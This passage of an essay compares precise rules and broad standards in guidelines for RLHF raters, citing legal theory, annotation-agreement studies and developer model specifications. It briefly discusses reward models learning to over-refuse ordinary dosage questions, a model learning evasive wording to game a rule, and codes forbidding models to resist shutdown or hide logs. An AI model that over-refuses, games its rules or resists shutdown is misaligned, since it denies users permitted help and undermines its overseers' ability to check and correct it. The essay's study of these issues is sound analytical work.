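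The following figures are invented. Suppose the dosage rule costs $50,000 to draft, because pharmacists and lawyers have to decide what counts as a dosage and then test the wording on raters. Each label costs $0.80, made up of $0.30 for the rater's time and $0.50 for errors (5% of labels are wrong, at $10 each). The pharmacist standard costs $5,000 to draft. Its error rate is the same, but raters need longer to think, so their time costs $0.65 and each label $1.15. For n labels, the two cost the same when

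50,000 + 0.80n = 5,000 + 1.15n

which gives n = 45,000 / 0.35, or about 129,000 labels.

| Labels | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $66,000 | $28,000 |
| 129,000 | $153,200 | $153,350 |
| 500,000 | $450,000 | $580,000 |

A large developer might well get enough questions about common painkillers to pass the break-even point, but it will never get enough about snake antivenom. A sensible guideline could therefore have a rule for painkillers and leave antivenom to the pharmacist standard. However, this result is sensitive to the error rate. If the rule produced wrong labels 9% of the time instead of 5%, each label would cost $1.20, and the standard would be cheaper at any volume.

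A rule written in advance also reflects only what its writers knew at the time. If medical advice on a drug changes, a rater applying the pharmacist standard can follow the new advice at once, provided the rater has heard of it. A rater applying a fixed table has to wait for the table to be revised.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires, so a rule may shape conduct better than a standard whose content nobody knows until later. Raters are in a similar position. The pharmacist standard in theory requires them to look up each drug, but a rater short of time will probably guess, which leaves the developer with the drawbacks of a standard and little of its flexibility.

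Kaplow also warns against comparing a simple rule with a complex standard, as people often do when they complain that rules are over-inclusive. The dosage rule could have exceptions for figures printed on the packet and for users who may already have taken too much, and it could ban approving dangerous combinations of drugs. It would still be a rule, because its writers would have settled its content in advance. Raters can also apply a standard crudely. If they treat every question about medicines as one for a doctor, "what a careful pharmacist would withhold" will cover the paracetamol question too.

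### Errors that repeat

The cost comparison assigns $10 to every error, wherever it occurs. But a reward model learns from patterns, so errors that are all biased in the same direction do more damage than the same number of random errors.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 comparisons concern the daily limit for a painkiller, and in each of them the better reply gives the figure while the other refuses. Raters who follow the dosage rule will choose the refusal all 50 times. Their overall error rate is only 5%, but every label on this kind of question is wrong, so the reward model learns to score refusals higher there. If raters using the standard also make 50 errors, but spread evenly over the 1,000 comparisons, only two or three will fall among the painkiller questions, and raters will still choose the better reply on about 95% of them.

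The usual reward-model loss is the one Meta used for Llama 2, without the margin. If a share p of raters prefers one kind of reply, the gap in score that fits their choices best is

r₁ − r₂ = ln(p / (1 − p))

At 95%, the gap is about 2.9 in favour of giving the figure. Scattered errors weaken the preference compared with perfect labels but do not reverse it. When raters unanimously make the wrong choice, no finite gap fits best, so training keeps pushing the scores apart in the wrong direction until something else stops it.

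This is a serious objection to bad rules, but it supports standards only if raters' errors are scattered, and they may not be. Raters who fear blame for approving dangerous advice may all prefer refusals, and the standard would then produce the same 50 wrong labels as the rule. Having several raters vote would remove most of the scattered errors but none of the shared ones. A shared bias is also harder to find than a bad rule, since it can't be traced to a sentence in the guideline. When a developer discovers that the dosage rule is over-inclusive, it can amend the rule, search the data for every reply containing a dosage and have those replies relabelled.

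### What each side values

*The Justices of Rules and Standards* (Sullivan, 1992), a study of how US Supreme Court justices reason, shows that defenders of rules and defenders of standards appeal to overlapping values. Both appeal to fairness, for instance. Rules are defended as fair because they treat like cases alike, and defenders of standards reply that rules also treat unlike cases alike. Under the dosage rule, the worried paracetamol user gets the same refusal as someone who has hinted at planning an overdose.

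The two sides also disagree about freedom. Supporters of rules argue that people who know exactly where a legal line lies can plan their lives around it. Supporters of standards argue that a well-advised person can stay just inside the line and take advantage of somebody who doesn't know where it is. Most chatbot users have never seen the guideline, so neither point applies to them, but the second applies to the model. Training rewards whatever scores well, so under a rule against stating dosages, a model could learn to write "as much as you'd take for a bad migraine", which may be more dangerous than a number.

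Sullivan's last pair of arguments is about who should decide. The argument for rules is that they leave the choice of values to the legislature, which voters can remove, while the argument for standards is that they make the judge face that choice and take responsibility for it. The first argument is somewhat weaker for labelling because a company writes the rules, but a rule does at least make clear that the company made the choice. What the developer wants from its raters matters more. In Coyne's terms, a developer that treats raters as an extension of itself has good reason to write rules. A developer that wants evidence of what the community finds offensive would learn nothing from a rule listing the offensive words, because it would already have decided which words are offensive.

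Kennedy also connects the form of a directive to its politics, finding that lawyers who favour rules in private law tend to appeal to individualism, while those who favour standards tend to appeal to altruism. A rule lets people pursue their own interests up to a known limit, whereas a standard such as good faith requires them to consider the other party. Similarly, the dosage rule for medicines gives the company an easy way to show that it was careful, while the pharmacist standard makes the rater think about what the user needs.

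The link is weak, though. Sullivan found that conservative justices differed, with Antonin Scalia favouring rules and Sandra Day O'Connor favouring standards. In *The Jurisprudence of the Rehnquist Court*, Sullivan (1998) observes that the Court never moved as far to the right as people had predicted. Some conservatives' preference for standards is a plausible part of the reason. Likewise, a developer's preference for rules is weak evidence that it is protecting itself, since it may just have many inexperienced raters.

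### How the two forms converge in use

The wording of a directive doesn't fully determine how people apply it. *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (Schauer, 2005) describes how people given a standard tend to turn it into rules, partly because making a fresh choice every time is a burden. For example, courts deciding what is "reasonable" develop tests with numbered parts. In a 2003 article, Schauer had argued that rules also drift toward standards, because people look for an exception when a rule produces an absurd result. Enough exceptions turn the rule into something like a standard.

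A rater who has judged 300 replies by the pharmacist standard may well have settled on a private shortcut, such as marking down any reply that contains a number of milligrams. This shortcut is effectively the dosage rule, but the developer hasn't written, tested or seen it. Meanwhile, a rater applying the dosage rule may decide that it wasn't meant to cover figures printed on the packet. If both things happen, the two guidelines will produce more similar labels than their wording suggests.

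Developers have revised their guidelines both toward precise rules and toward broad standards. OpenAI replaced "potentially harmful" with narrower questions, while DeepMind added a broad rule on harassment to its narrow ones. Schauer's evidence, however, comes from courts, where judges publish their tests and later judges adopt them. Raters' shortcuts are private and may differ from one rater to the next, so a single standard could turn into many different rules. Experiments would need to test whether a more detailed text would make those raters agree.

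One remedy is to write the shortcuts down. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, generally favours precise rules. It recommended that the Securities and Exchange Commission state as rules, as far as feasible, the interpretations it was already applying when companies asked whether they had to register. A developer whose supervisors keep answering the same question about dosages in a chat channel could likewise turn their answers into a rule, since the supervisors have already done much of the thinking needed to write it.

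### Where developers now stand

The leading developers have recently explained their own choices between precise rules and broad standards in documents about how their models should behave. These specifications are written mainly for the models, but they also matter to raters because developers want the training data to match them.

Anthropic has moved furthest towards judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values the company wants its Claude models to have. They call the document the final authority and say all other guidance and training should be consistent with it. They accept that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to get around. They would use rules where errors would have severe consequences, where individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of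 a firm commitment would invite manipulation. A few "hard constraints", such as a ban on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, apply whatever the arguments against them. Otherwise they generally prefer judgement, and they try to explain the rules they impose.

Their first reason is that Claude is highly capable, so Anthropic should trust it as people trust an experienced professional. Their second is about how training generalises. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when that doesn't help, Claude might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. On this view, the damage from the dosage rule could extend well beyond questions about medicines. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an assessment in the *California Law Review*, describes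 the approach as based on a hope that a model able to understand reasons will generalise better than one trained to follow rules.

Neither reason transfers easily to human raters. Few raters have expertise comparable to an experienced pharmacist's, and Askell and colleagues themselves treat unreliable judgement as a reason to use rules. Explaining a rule to raters may help them apply it, but in ordinary RLHF the explanation never reaches the model. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic also uses the constitution to create synthetic training data, so the training text can include the reasons directly.

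Some critics doubt that the approach works for the model either. IT Pro's opinion piece *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* objects that wanting Claude to "understand and ideally agree" with its limits looks like an invitation to debate them. The hard constraints answer this fairly well, since Claude is supposed to keep to them even if someone persuades it that ethics requires otherwise. The objection is stronger where no hard constraint applies, such as when a user claims to be a nurse and argues patiently for a dangerous dose.

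Shany (2026), in *Evaluating the New Constitution*, examines what is lost when the constitution doesn't name human rights explicitly, particularly if developers use the models it governs for surveillance or in armed conflict. A named right works a little like a rule, because it is harder to overlook than a general instruction to be ethical. But Shany also credits the constitution with concrete tools, including definitions, examples and ranked priorities, which make it less open-ended than an instruction to "use good judgement".

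Some evidence supports Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI 'constitution' shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (March 2026) reported a test in which newer models trained on the constitution broke its requirements much less often than older ones. The newer models probably differed in other ways too, so the constitution may not explain all of the improvement. To run the test, the researchers first had to divide the document into 205 rules, an example of Schauer's rulification. Even a developer that prefers judgement needs something close to rules to measure compliance.

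OpenAI relies more on ranking instructions by authority. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets out overarching goals but describes them as too broad to dictate specific actions when they conflict, so it adds a chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each policy and instruction has an authority level, and the model gives priority to the higher one. If a pharmacy instructs the model in its app never to discuss doses and a user asks about a dose, the pharmacy's instruction normally wins because developers rank above users, and the model doesn't have to decide who has the better argument. Worked examples then show what the broader provisions mean in practice, much as court decisions clarify a legal standard.

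Rank settles which instruction prevails but not what an instruction means. If the pharmacy had told the model to "be careful about doses", the chain of command would not help with the paracetamol question. Rank also doesn't help when two provisions at the same level conflict, and researchers have found contradictions in the *Model Spec*. The worked examples ought to resolve some of these problems, but *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of an earlier edition, argues that they are often "most convenient world" cases, in which the facts make the right answer easy. An example in which a user openly plans an overdose teaches a reader very little about what "be careful about doses" means. The paracetamol question would be a more useful example, because reasonable readers could get it wrong.

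Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a 37-page document published in September 2026, is the most rule-like in its treatment of human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the code comes first, the policies of the business deploying the model second and users' preferences third. Models must never resist shutdown or hide records of their actions from human auditors. Long autonomous tasks need an agreed stopping condition, and a model that reaches it may not continue without new authorisation. A model must fail a task if it can complete it only by meaningfully violating the code.

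These are good subjects for rules. An auditor can check from a log whether a model continued past its stopping condition, without judging anyone's intentions. A wrong exception could do great harm, while an unnecessary stop usually means only some lost work. Askell and colleagues' conditions for using rules also support using them here, and Askell and colleagues also put human oversight first among Claude's priorities. The two companies therefore differ less about shutdown than about ordinary requests.

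For ordinary requests, Microsoft's approach is more open to the complaint about over-inclusion. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) lists violent content among the things models must not generate. Read literally, this would stop models from helping a novelist with a murder scene, which OpenAI's raters allowed in 2022. The word "meaningfully" in the clause about failing a task also reintroduces judgement, since somebody must decide which violations are too slight to matter. Microsoft has time to change both. It was not yet training models on the draft when it opened the consultation, and it planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027.

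## Whether more detailed guidelines make raters agree

More detailed guidelines have sometimes raised agreement among raters a great deal, but have often made no difference. Researchers have tested this with legal documents, social media posts and medical images. They have also compared nursing-home inspectors who worked under broad standards with others who worked under hundreds of rules, a case where the extra detail may even have lowered agreement.

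### Longer instructions that changed little

In a lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that bear on the case. A senior lawyer decides what counts as relevant, and junior reviewers apply that decision to each document. Webber, Toth and Desamito (2012), in *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement*, tested whether more detailed instructions would make such reviewers more consistent. Toth and Desamito, then final-year high-school students working as interns, judged the documents. For some documents, they had only a one-sentence topic description, which covered anything about altering, destroying or keeping documents and other evidence. For the rest, they had five pages of guidelines from a senior lawyer who had spent dozens of hours discussing the topic with research teams.

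Webber (2012) gives the figures in a talk on the experiment, *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?* The students judged about 234 documents under each set of instructions. Kappa between them was 0.519 with the short description and 0.528 with the guidelines. One student's agreement with the official labels rose from 0.454 to 0.555, while the other's fell from 0.710 to 0.637. Neither increase was statistically significant, but Webber chose the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.23, so the experiment could easily have missed a rise of 0.1. The result is evidence against a dramatic improvement for two readers and one topic, though the guidelines could still have produced a smaller, useful one.

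Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, tested a much shorter text, Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. They asked 56 people whether each of 20 German tweets about refugees was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was. Of these, 25 saw the definition above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.18 and 0.29 for every question in both groups, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is tolerable.

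The definition did change people's answers. Those who saw it wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% in the other group, and they nearly always gave the same answer about banning a tweet as about whether it was hate speech. They had apparently accepted Twitter's view that hateful tweets should be banned, but the definition didn't help them agree on which tweets were hateful. It forbade attacks on people because of race, national origin, religion and several other traits, but didn't mention refugees or explain what counts as an attack. Ross and colleagues give "the refugees will live off our money" as one example of an unclear case.

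In a much larger experiment, researchers asked 156 professional annotators at four companies and 708 crowdworkers to outline the surgical instruments in frames from videos of keyhole surgery. This produced 14,040 annotated images. Each person received one of three sets of instructions: 168 words of basic text, 446 words that added counter-examples and unusual cases, or 961 words with pictures. The researchers compared the outlines with high-quality reference outlines, so they measured accuracy instead of agreement.

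Lengthening the instructions from 168 words to 446 made no significant difference, although professional annotators had said in a survey that fuller text would help. The version with pictures cut the odds of a severe error, such as missing an instrument altogether, to about 0.37 times the odds with basic text. Most of the improvement came on difficult images, such as those with poor light or crossing instruments. This version also had twice as many words as the next longest, so the pictures may not explain all of the improvement. The choice of workers mattered more than any of the instructions. Under the same conditions, a professional's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times a crowdworker's.

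### Full criteria for hate speech

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports the clearest gain in agreement. It distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own beliefs as they would in a survey, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply one belief written down in the guideline. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, whereas a social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones. In Coyne's terms, prescriptive raters are an extension of the designers, and descriptive raters supply evidence about a community's views.

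To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 crowdworkers in Britain label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They picked tweets on which three earlier raters had split two to one. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Question put to the group | Text supplied | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
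| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The two measures together imply that the rarer label made up about a fifth of the labels in every group, so a change in the mix of labels does not explain the higher kappa. Only the full guidelines raised agreement. The most useful comparison is the group with the one-sentence definition, whose members had to decide whether a post was abusive and whether it targeted a protected group. They disagreed as much as people giving their own opinions, which fits what Ross and colleagues found with Twitter's definition.

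In the published prompts, however, only the raters with full guidelines also read that the researchers wanted objective judgements and that raters should disregard their own feelings. That instruction could account for part of the gain, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the guidelines.

### Inspectors with 31 standards and inspectors with hundreds of rules

Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, reached a more surprising result by comparing how Australia and the United States inspected nursing homes. From 1987, Australian inspectors applied 31 broad standards, such as providing a "homelike environment" and respecting residents' dignity. American inspectors had hundreds of federal rules, and most had to check more than a thousand rules once state rules were included. The Braithwaites at first thought the Australian standards could not possibly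 be reliable.

To measure reliability in Australia, the researchers placed an experienced nurse in each of about 50 homes at the same time as the official team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team did not discuss the standards during the visit, and each then rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The nurse and the team gave the same rating on homelike environment in 88% of homes, and their total scores had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect.

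The American figures come from three earlier studies, which counted how many of the faults cited by one team were also cited by the other. In Wisconsin, state and federal teams visited 20 homes about a month apart and agreed on 8% of 437 faults. In New York and Massachusetts, teams that visited 13 homes at the same time agreed on 58% of faults. In Tennessee, a second team visited 21 homes after a one-day gap and cited only 25% of the rules the first team had cited.

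These percentages can't be compared directly with the Australian ones, which also count agreement that a home had not broken a rule. Suppose two teams check 100 rules and each cites five breaches, two of which both teams cite. They agree on 94% of the rules by the Australian method, but on only 25% by the American method, which counts two agreements out of the eight breaches that either team cited.

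Braithwaite and Braithwaite partly anticipated this objection. On 12 of the 31 Australian standards, fewer than half the ratings were "met", and the nurse and the team agreed about failures as often as about passes. The difference between the countries is therefore probably real, but much smaller than the gap between 88% and 8%.

The Australian and American inspections also differed in more than the number of rules. After a visit, Australian teams discussed the evidence on each standard in turn, while American teams generally discussed only the problems. Almost all Australian directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards. American inspectors spent much of their time selecting random samples of residents and filling in forms, and in two of the three American studies the second team went in after the first had left. The Braithwaites also suspected that inspectors in different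 Australian states applied the standards differently, but their study didn't test this. They accept that their hypothesis "may simply not be true".

Evidence from within the United States helps a little because it holds the country constant. Two-person teams in Wisconsin rated nursing homes on just 11 criteria with a reliability of 0.78, so American raters could evidently be consistent when they had a short list. In a later sample of 65 homes, though, a version of this simple measure had almost no correlation (0.12) with the number of faults government inspectors cited.

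After watching 103 inspections in the two countries, the Braithwaites concluded that the long list of rules was a cause of the trouble. Inspectors could not keep so many rules in mind, so they formed an overall impression of what was wrong and then looked for a rule to cite. One inspector said they repeatedly used about a tenth of the state rules and never used most of them. Another admitted that an inspector might find no rule that fitted and have to "mush it in". The extra rules gave inspectors more discretion, because they could cite the same fault under one rule, three or none. A rater who feels that a reply is wrong could similarly search a long guideline for a clause to justify the label.

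### Evidence from preference labels

Nobody appears to have repeated Röttger and colleagues' experiment with the comparisons between replies that RLHF uses, though recent work shows how much raters still disagree. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's raters did for InstructGPT. Kappa was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for reports on law and regulation, and 0.35 for those on the arts.

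*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that experts agreed less when the systems they compared were close in quality, so agreement might fall even as a developer improves its guideline, if its models also become closer in quality. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the typical rater in two preference datasets treated similar prompts inconsistently. A clearer guideline could help raters who waver between two readings of it, but it probably would not help those with no settled preference unless it specified what to prefer.

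*RubricBench* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of detail. Raters chose between two replies using a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. They picked the reference answer 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini model. Guessing would give 50%. Raters had explicit criteria in both cases, so the difference came from the content of the criteria. The human rubrics probably had an advantage, since they belonged to the same benchmark as the reference answers.

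Another way to add detail is to divide up the judgement. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), experts rated answers to medical questions either as a whole or sentence by sentence. Rating by sentence worked better for judging correctness, but experts agreed poorly under both methods on whether an answer communicated risks. Rating by sentence also took 460 seconds per answer instead of 239, though rating only three sentences from each answer removed most of the extra time without reducing agreement.

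### Which details help

Some of these results make sense if detail helps only when it names something a rater can find in the item. A note that "half of what you took yesterday" counts as a dosage settles a case. The lawyer's five pages, however, listed "non-routine" editing of documents, in particular editing meant to eliminate information, so a student reading an email still had to decide what was routine and what the editor had meant to do. The Braithwaites noticed that American regulators often did the same, replacing one vague term with three.

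The nursing homes look like a counter-example, since few words are vaguer than "homelike". But Australian inspectors could make the word concrete by asking residents, for instance, whether they felt free to put up personal mementos. The inspectors relied more on shared practice than on the text to decide what to check. A developer could build up a similar practice with a small, stable team of raters, but this would be much harder with ten thousand contractors.

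Raters also have to read the guidelines and remember them. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, they had to click a link to see the criteria, and the jump in agreement suggests that most of them did. Ross and colleagues displayed their definition above every tweet, so forgetting probably doesn't explain their result. Forgetting is more plausible with long guidelines, and Webber suggested that people may be unable to keep so many instructions in mind.

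*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) gives figures for six tasks with five human raters each. In the task with the longest guideline, about 27,500 characters, at least four of the five raters chose the same label for only 45% of items. In the task with the shortest guideline, about 3,900 characters, they did so for 90%. But the first task also had by far the longest items, and difficult tasks tend to have long guidelines, so the guideline's length may not have caused the disagreement.

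Recording how raters use the guidelines would give better evidence. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), raters rarely note the provision behind each label. If they did, developers could see which provisions nobody uses. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse tracking to follow how raters read a prompt and two replies. Agreement was higher when raters re-read and lower when they spent a long time reading, perhaps because hard items take longer. The same technique could show which parts of a guideline raters consult.

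Raters may learn more from having their labels corrected than from reading the guidelines. For *Applicability Condition Extraction for Therapeutic Drug-Disease Relations* (2026), two graduate students labelled medical abstracts in batches of 200. They had a written guideline and had passed trial sessions, but initially agreed only 61% of the time. After each batch, one of the researchers settled their disagreements and sent them the corrected labels. By the final batch they agreed 86% of the time, though practice probably accounts for some of the rise. Webber's students also reviewed some of their documents together, and one of them then agreed significantly more with the official labels. Webber suspected that the other student had simply persuaded this one.

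Worked examples seem to improve agreement more than explanation does. *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025) describes raters who looked for lazy thinking in reviews of scientific papers. Their kappa was 0.32 with the first guideline, 0.36 after the researchers added text from a second one, and 0.48 after they added an example of each kind of lazy thinking. The rounds took place in that order, so the raters also had more practice by the third.

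The lawyer's guidelines did not improve agreement, even though they contained several examples. One was an email that said "I kept all my files on the share drive", given as relevant to the topic of keeping evidence. This case is fairly easy once the reader knows that keeping files counts. The pictures of surgical instruments included rare and awkward cases, and they helped most with difficult images. This suggests that guideline writers should use borderline cases as examples, though no experiment has directly compared easy examples with hard ones.

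Some disagreement will remain under any guideline because it comes from the items being rated. Chandar, Webber and Carterette, in *Document Features Predicting Assessor Disagreement*, studied documents that three people had judged for relevance to 48 topics. The judges disagreed more about documents that shifted between subjects. They also disagreed more about documents that scored as easy to read, possibly because many of these were transcripts of speeches and interviews.

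### What examples cost

People imitate examples in ways the guideline writers did not intend. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets of questions that crowdworkers had written to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared one pattern of wording, and about 60% of the questions in the datasets followed it too. For a task about the duration of events, all three examples used the phrase "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions.

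"How long" might just be the natural way to ask about duration. To check, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions from the instructions with and without the examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For a second task, 32% of the questions written with examples began "What is the name", compared with 8% of those written without. The test was small, but the differences are large. When the researchers trained a small model only on questions that followed the examples' pattern, it scored on average about a quarter lower on questions that didn't. For a larger model, the drop was 8%.

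Because these crowdworkers were writing questions, the finding applies most directly to raters who write model answers, and only by analogy to those who choose between replies. It still strengthens the concern about the Beijing example in the Chinese draft standard.

Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples, and suggest giving each worker a different random sample from a growing pool. This prevents a shared bias, but in labelling it could also reduce agreement, because raters who have seen different examples may judge borderline cases differently.

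### Agreement and correctness

The Braithwaites compare raters who share a mistake to a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long, so its measurements are consistent but always wrong. What counts as a mistake depends on the purpose of the labelling. In prescriptive annotation, the correct label is the one the guideline's writers intended. In descriptive annotation, no single label is correct, and high agreement means only that the raters think alike.

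Webber's pilot experiment, on a different topic, illustrates how raters can agree more with each other while becoming less correct. With detailed guidelines, kappa between the two students rose from 0.229 to 0.275, but their agreement with the official labels fell from 0.557 to 0.439 for one student and from 0.417 to 0.294 for the other. With only about 80 documents for each set of instructions, none of these changes was significant.

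Australian nursing-home inspectors agreed partly because they all ended their checks at the same point. To find out whether residents controlled their own money, they asked the manager how the system worked, looked at its paperwork and asked residents and visitors about problems. Inspectors who did this tended to reach the same rating. An inspector who also audited the accounts might have found that the home was defrauding a resident, and would then have disagreed with the others. American inspectors systematically checked how staff gave out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, a problem that the Australian inspections consistently missed.

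Detailed instructions can cause a more accurate judgement to be counted as an error. A protocol in New York required inspectors to judge from a patient's chart whether a bedsore was improving. One inspector watched the staff treat the patient and found that the sore was getting worse. The evaluators attributed the resulting disagreement to the inspector doing more than the instructions required. A rater would lower agreement in the same way by taking into account a dangerous combination of warfarin and ibuprofen when the rule covers only whether the reply states a dosage.

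To measure correctness, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from the raters. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created one by varying the prompts to an AI model so that it answered 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers then judged the answers, either by scoring them against a detailed rubric or by choosing the better of two. Rankings based on the choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores, and choosing took less than half as long as scoring.

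The advantage was smaller for individual judgements. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order 67% of the time, while their rubric scores matched it 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The detail in the rubrics may not explain this gap, since people generally find it easier to compare two things than to score one alone. The intended order is also correct only if the prompts designed to produce worse answers did so, although a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience had judged the differences realistic.

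## Reading a guideline by its letter or by its purpose

The New York inspector who examined a patient's bedsore instead of judging it from the chart served the inspection's aim by departing from its wording. Raters face the same choice when a guideline's wording favours one label and its aim another. Textualists read a provision by the ordinary meaning of its words, while purposivists read it by its aim. Lawyers have debated these approaches at length, and experiments now provide some evidence about which one ordinary people use.

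### No vehicles in the park

The most famous example in this debate is a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, used it to argue that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are in the penumbra, where logic can't settle the matter and somebody has to take responsibility for deciding. Hart thought that a sound decision there depends on some idea of what the law ought to be.

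Hart therefore rejected literalism in doubtful cases, thinking it no better than tossing a coin. A literalist judge could take the car as the standard vehicle and define a vehicle by the car's features, as something that runs on land, carries a person and propels itself. That judge would ban a child's electric toy car and allow bicycles, whatever the effect on people in the park.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, objected to the idea of a core. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it isn't obvious that the rule should keep it out. According to Fuller, an ordinary car seems an easy case only because readers have taken the rule's purpose into account without noticing. A car is unwelcome whether the rule exists to keep the park quiet or to keep people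 safe.

Fuller also imagines a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. One passenger, waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, sits upright and snores. Another man has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has slept, yet Fuller doubts that a judge would be unfaithful to the law if he freed the passenger and fined the other man.

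Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller's "purpose" is the aim a reasonable person would see in the rule, which may differ from what its drafters intended. He also thinks the deeper disagreement is about formality, meaning how far officials should stick to the wording when the result seems wrong. Labelling projects, like legal systems, can differ on this.

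### A reply that tells someone to call an ambulance

Suppose raters have a guideline to "mark down replies that give medical advice". A user writes that their father has crushing chest pain, and the chatbot replies, "Call an ambulance now." A textualist rater may mark the reply down because telling somebody what to do about a symptom is medical advice. A purposivist would first ask why the guideline exists. If its purpose is to stop people relying on a chatbot when they need a doctor, the reply does what the developer wants.

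The purposive reading can also be the stricter one. Suppose a user asks about a burn and the chatbot writes, "Many people put butter on burns and find it soothing." A textualist might let this pass because it doesn't recommend anything, but a purposivist would mark it down because the user may well try butter, which is bad for burns.

Hart and Fuller could agree about the ambulance. "Medical advice" might mean any advice about health, or only the kind a clinician gives after considering the patient, so Hart could put the reply in the penumbra and decide by the instruction's purpose. They would be more likely to disagree if the chatbot added, "Have him chew an aspirin while you wait." That is medical advice in any ordinary sense, so for Hart the instruction covers it, even if the instruction is a bad one, while Fuller would still ask about the instruction's purpose.

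The aspirin reply also shows that a guideline's purpose can be as unclear as its wording. The advice may be acceptable if the developer wants to keep users safe, since emergency services often give it, but it isn't if the developer wants to avoid liability for medical instructions. When a guideline doesn't give the reason for an instruction, purposivist raters have to guess it, and they may guess differently. Schauer's distinction also applies to Coyne's extension role, in which raters are supposed to judge as the designers would but can usually infer from the text only what a reasonable developer would want.

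Raters may also infer a guideline's purpose from how it is applied. In four studies reported in *Purposes in law and in life*, Almeida, Knobe and colleagues found that people attribute purposes to rules by the same criteria they use for physical objects. People took a law's purpose to be the practice it currently serves, rather than what its makers intended or what morality would recommend. If raters think the same way, and their supervisors mostly enforce the medical instruction against replies that name drugs, they will conclude that the instruction is about drugs, whatever the policy team intended.

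### The modern arguments

Textualism is now the leading approach to interpreting statutes in American courts. A justice of the Alabama Supreme Court, writing for the Federalist Society, describes it as the doctrine that legal texts have an objective meaning, which judges must find and apply. The lecture *Textualism's Political Morality* adds that textualists keep this meaning separate from the judge's moral preferences. The same argument applies to raters, because a rater who claims to follow the aim of the medical instruction may instead be following a personal view about how cautious chatbots should be.

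Another argument for textualism is that laws are bargains. The Dispatch's *Textualism Is About Compromise* (2024) regards respect for those bargains as the theory's most valuable trait. It complains that Stephen Breyer, a retired Supreme Court justice who favours a rival approach, overlooks this. Guidelines can be bargains too. Suppose a developer's lawyers wanted to penalise every reply about health, its product team wanted no restriction, and they settled on "medical advice". A rater who stretches the instruction to cover the butter reply gives the lawyers something they failed to win. Textualists also appeal to equal treatment, although *Textualism as an Equality Practice?* says their method protects only incompletely against inequality.

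Textualism can produce results that the people who wrote the law would not have expected. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, which Eskridge and Nourse (2021) credit with making textualism national news, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects gay and transgender employees. The Act forbids discrimination because of sex. An employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, treats him worse because of his sex. The dissenting justices also argued from the ordinary meaning of the words but reached the opposite conclusion.

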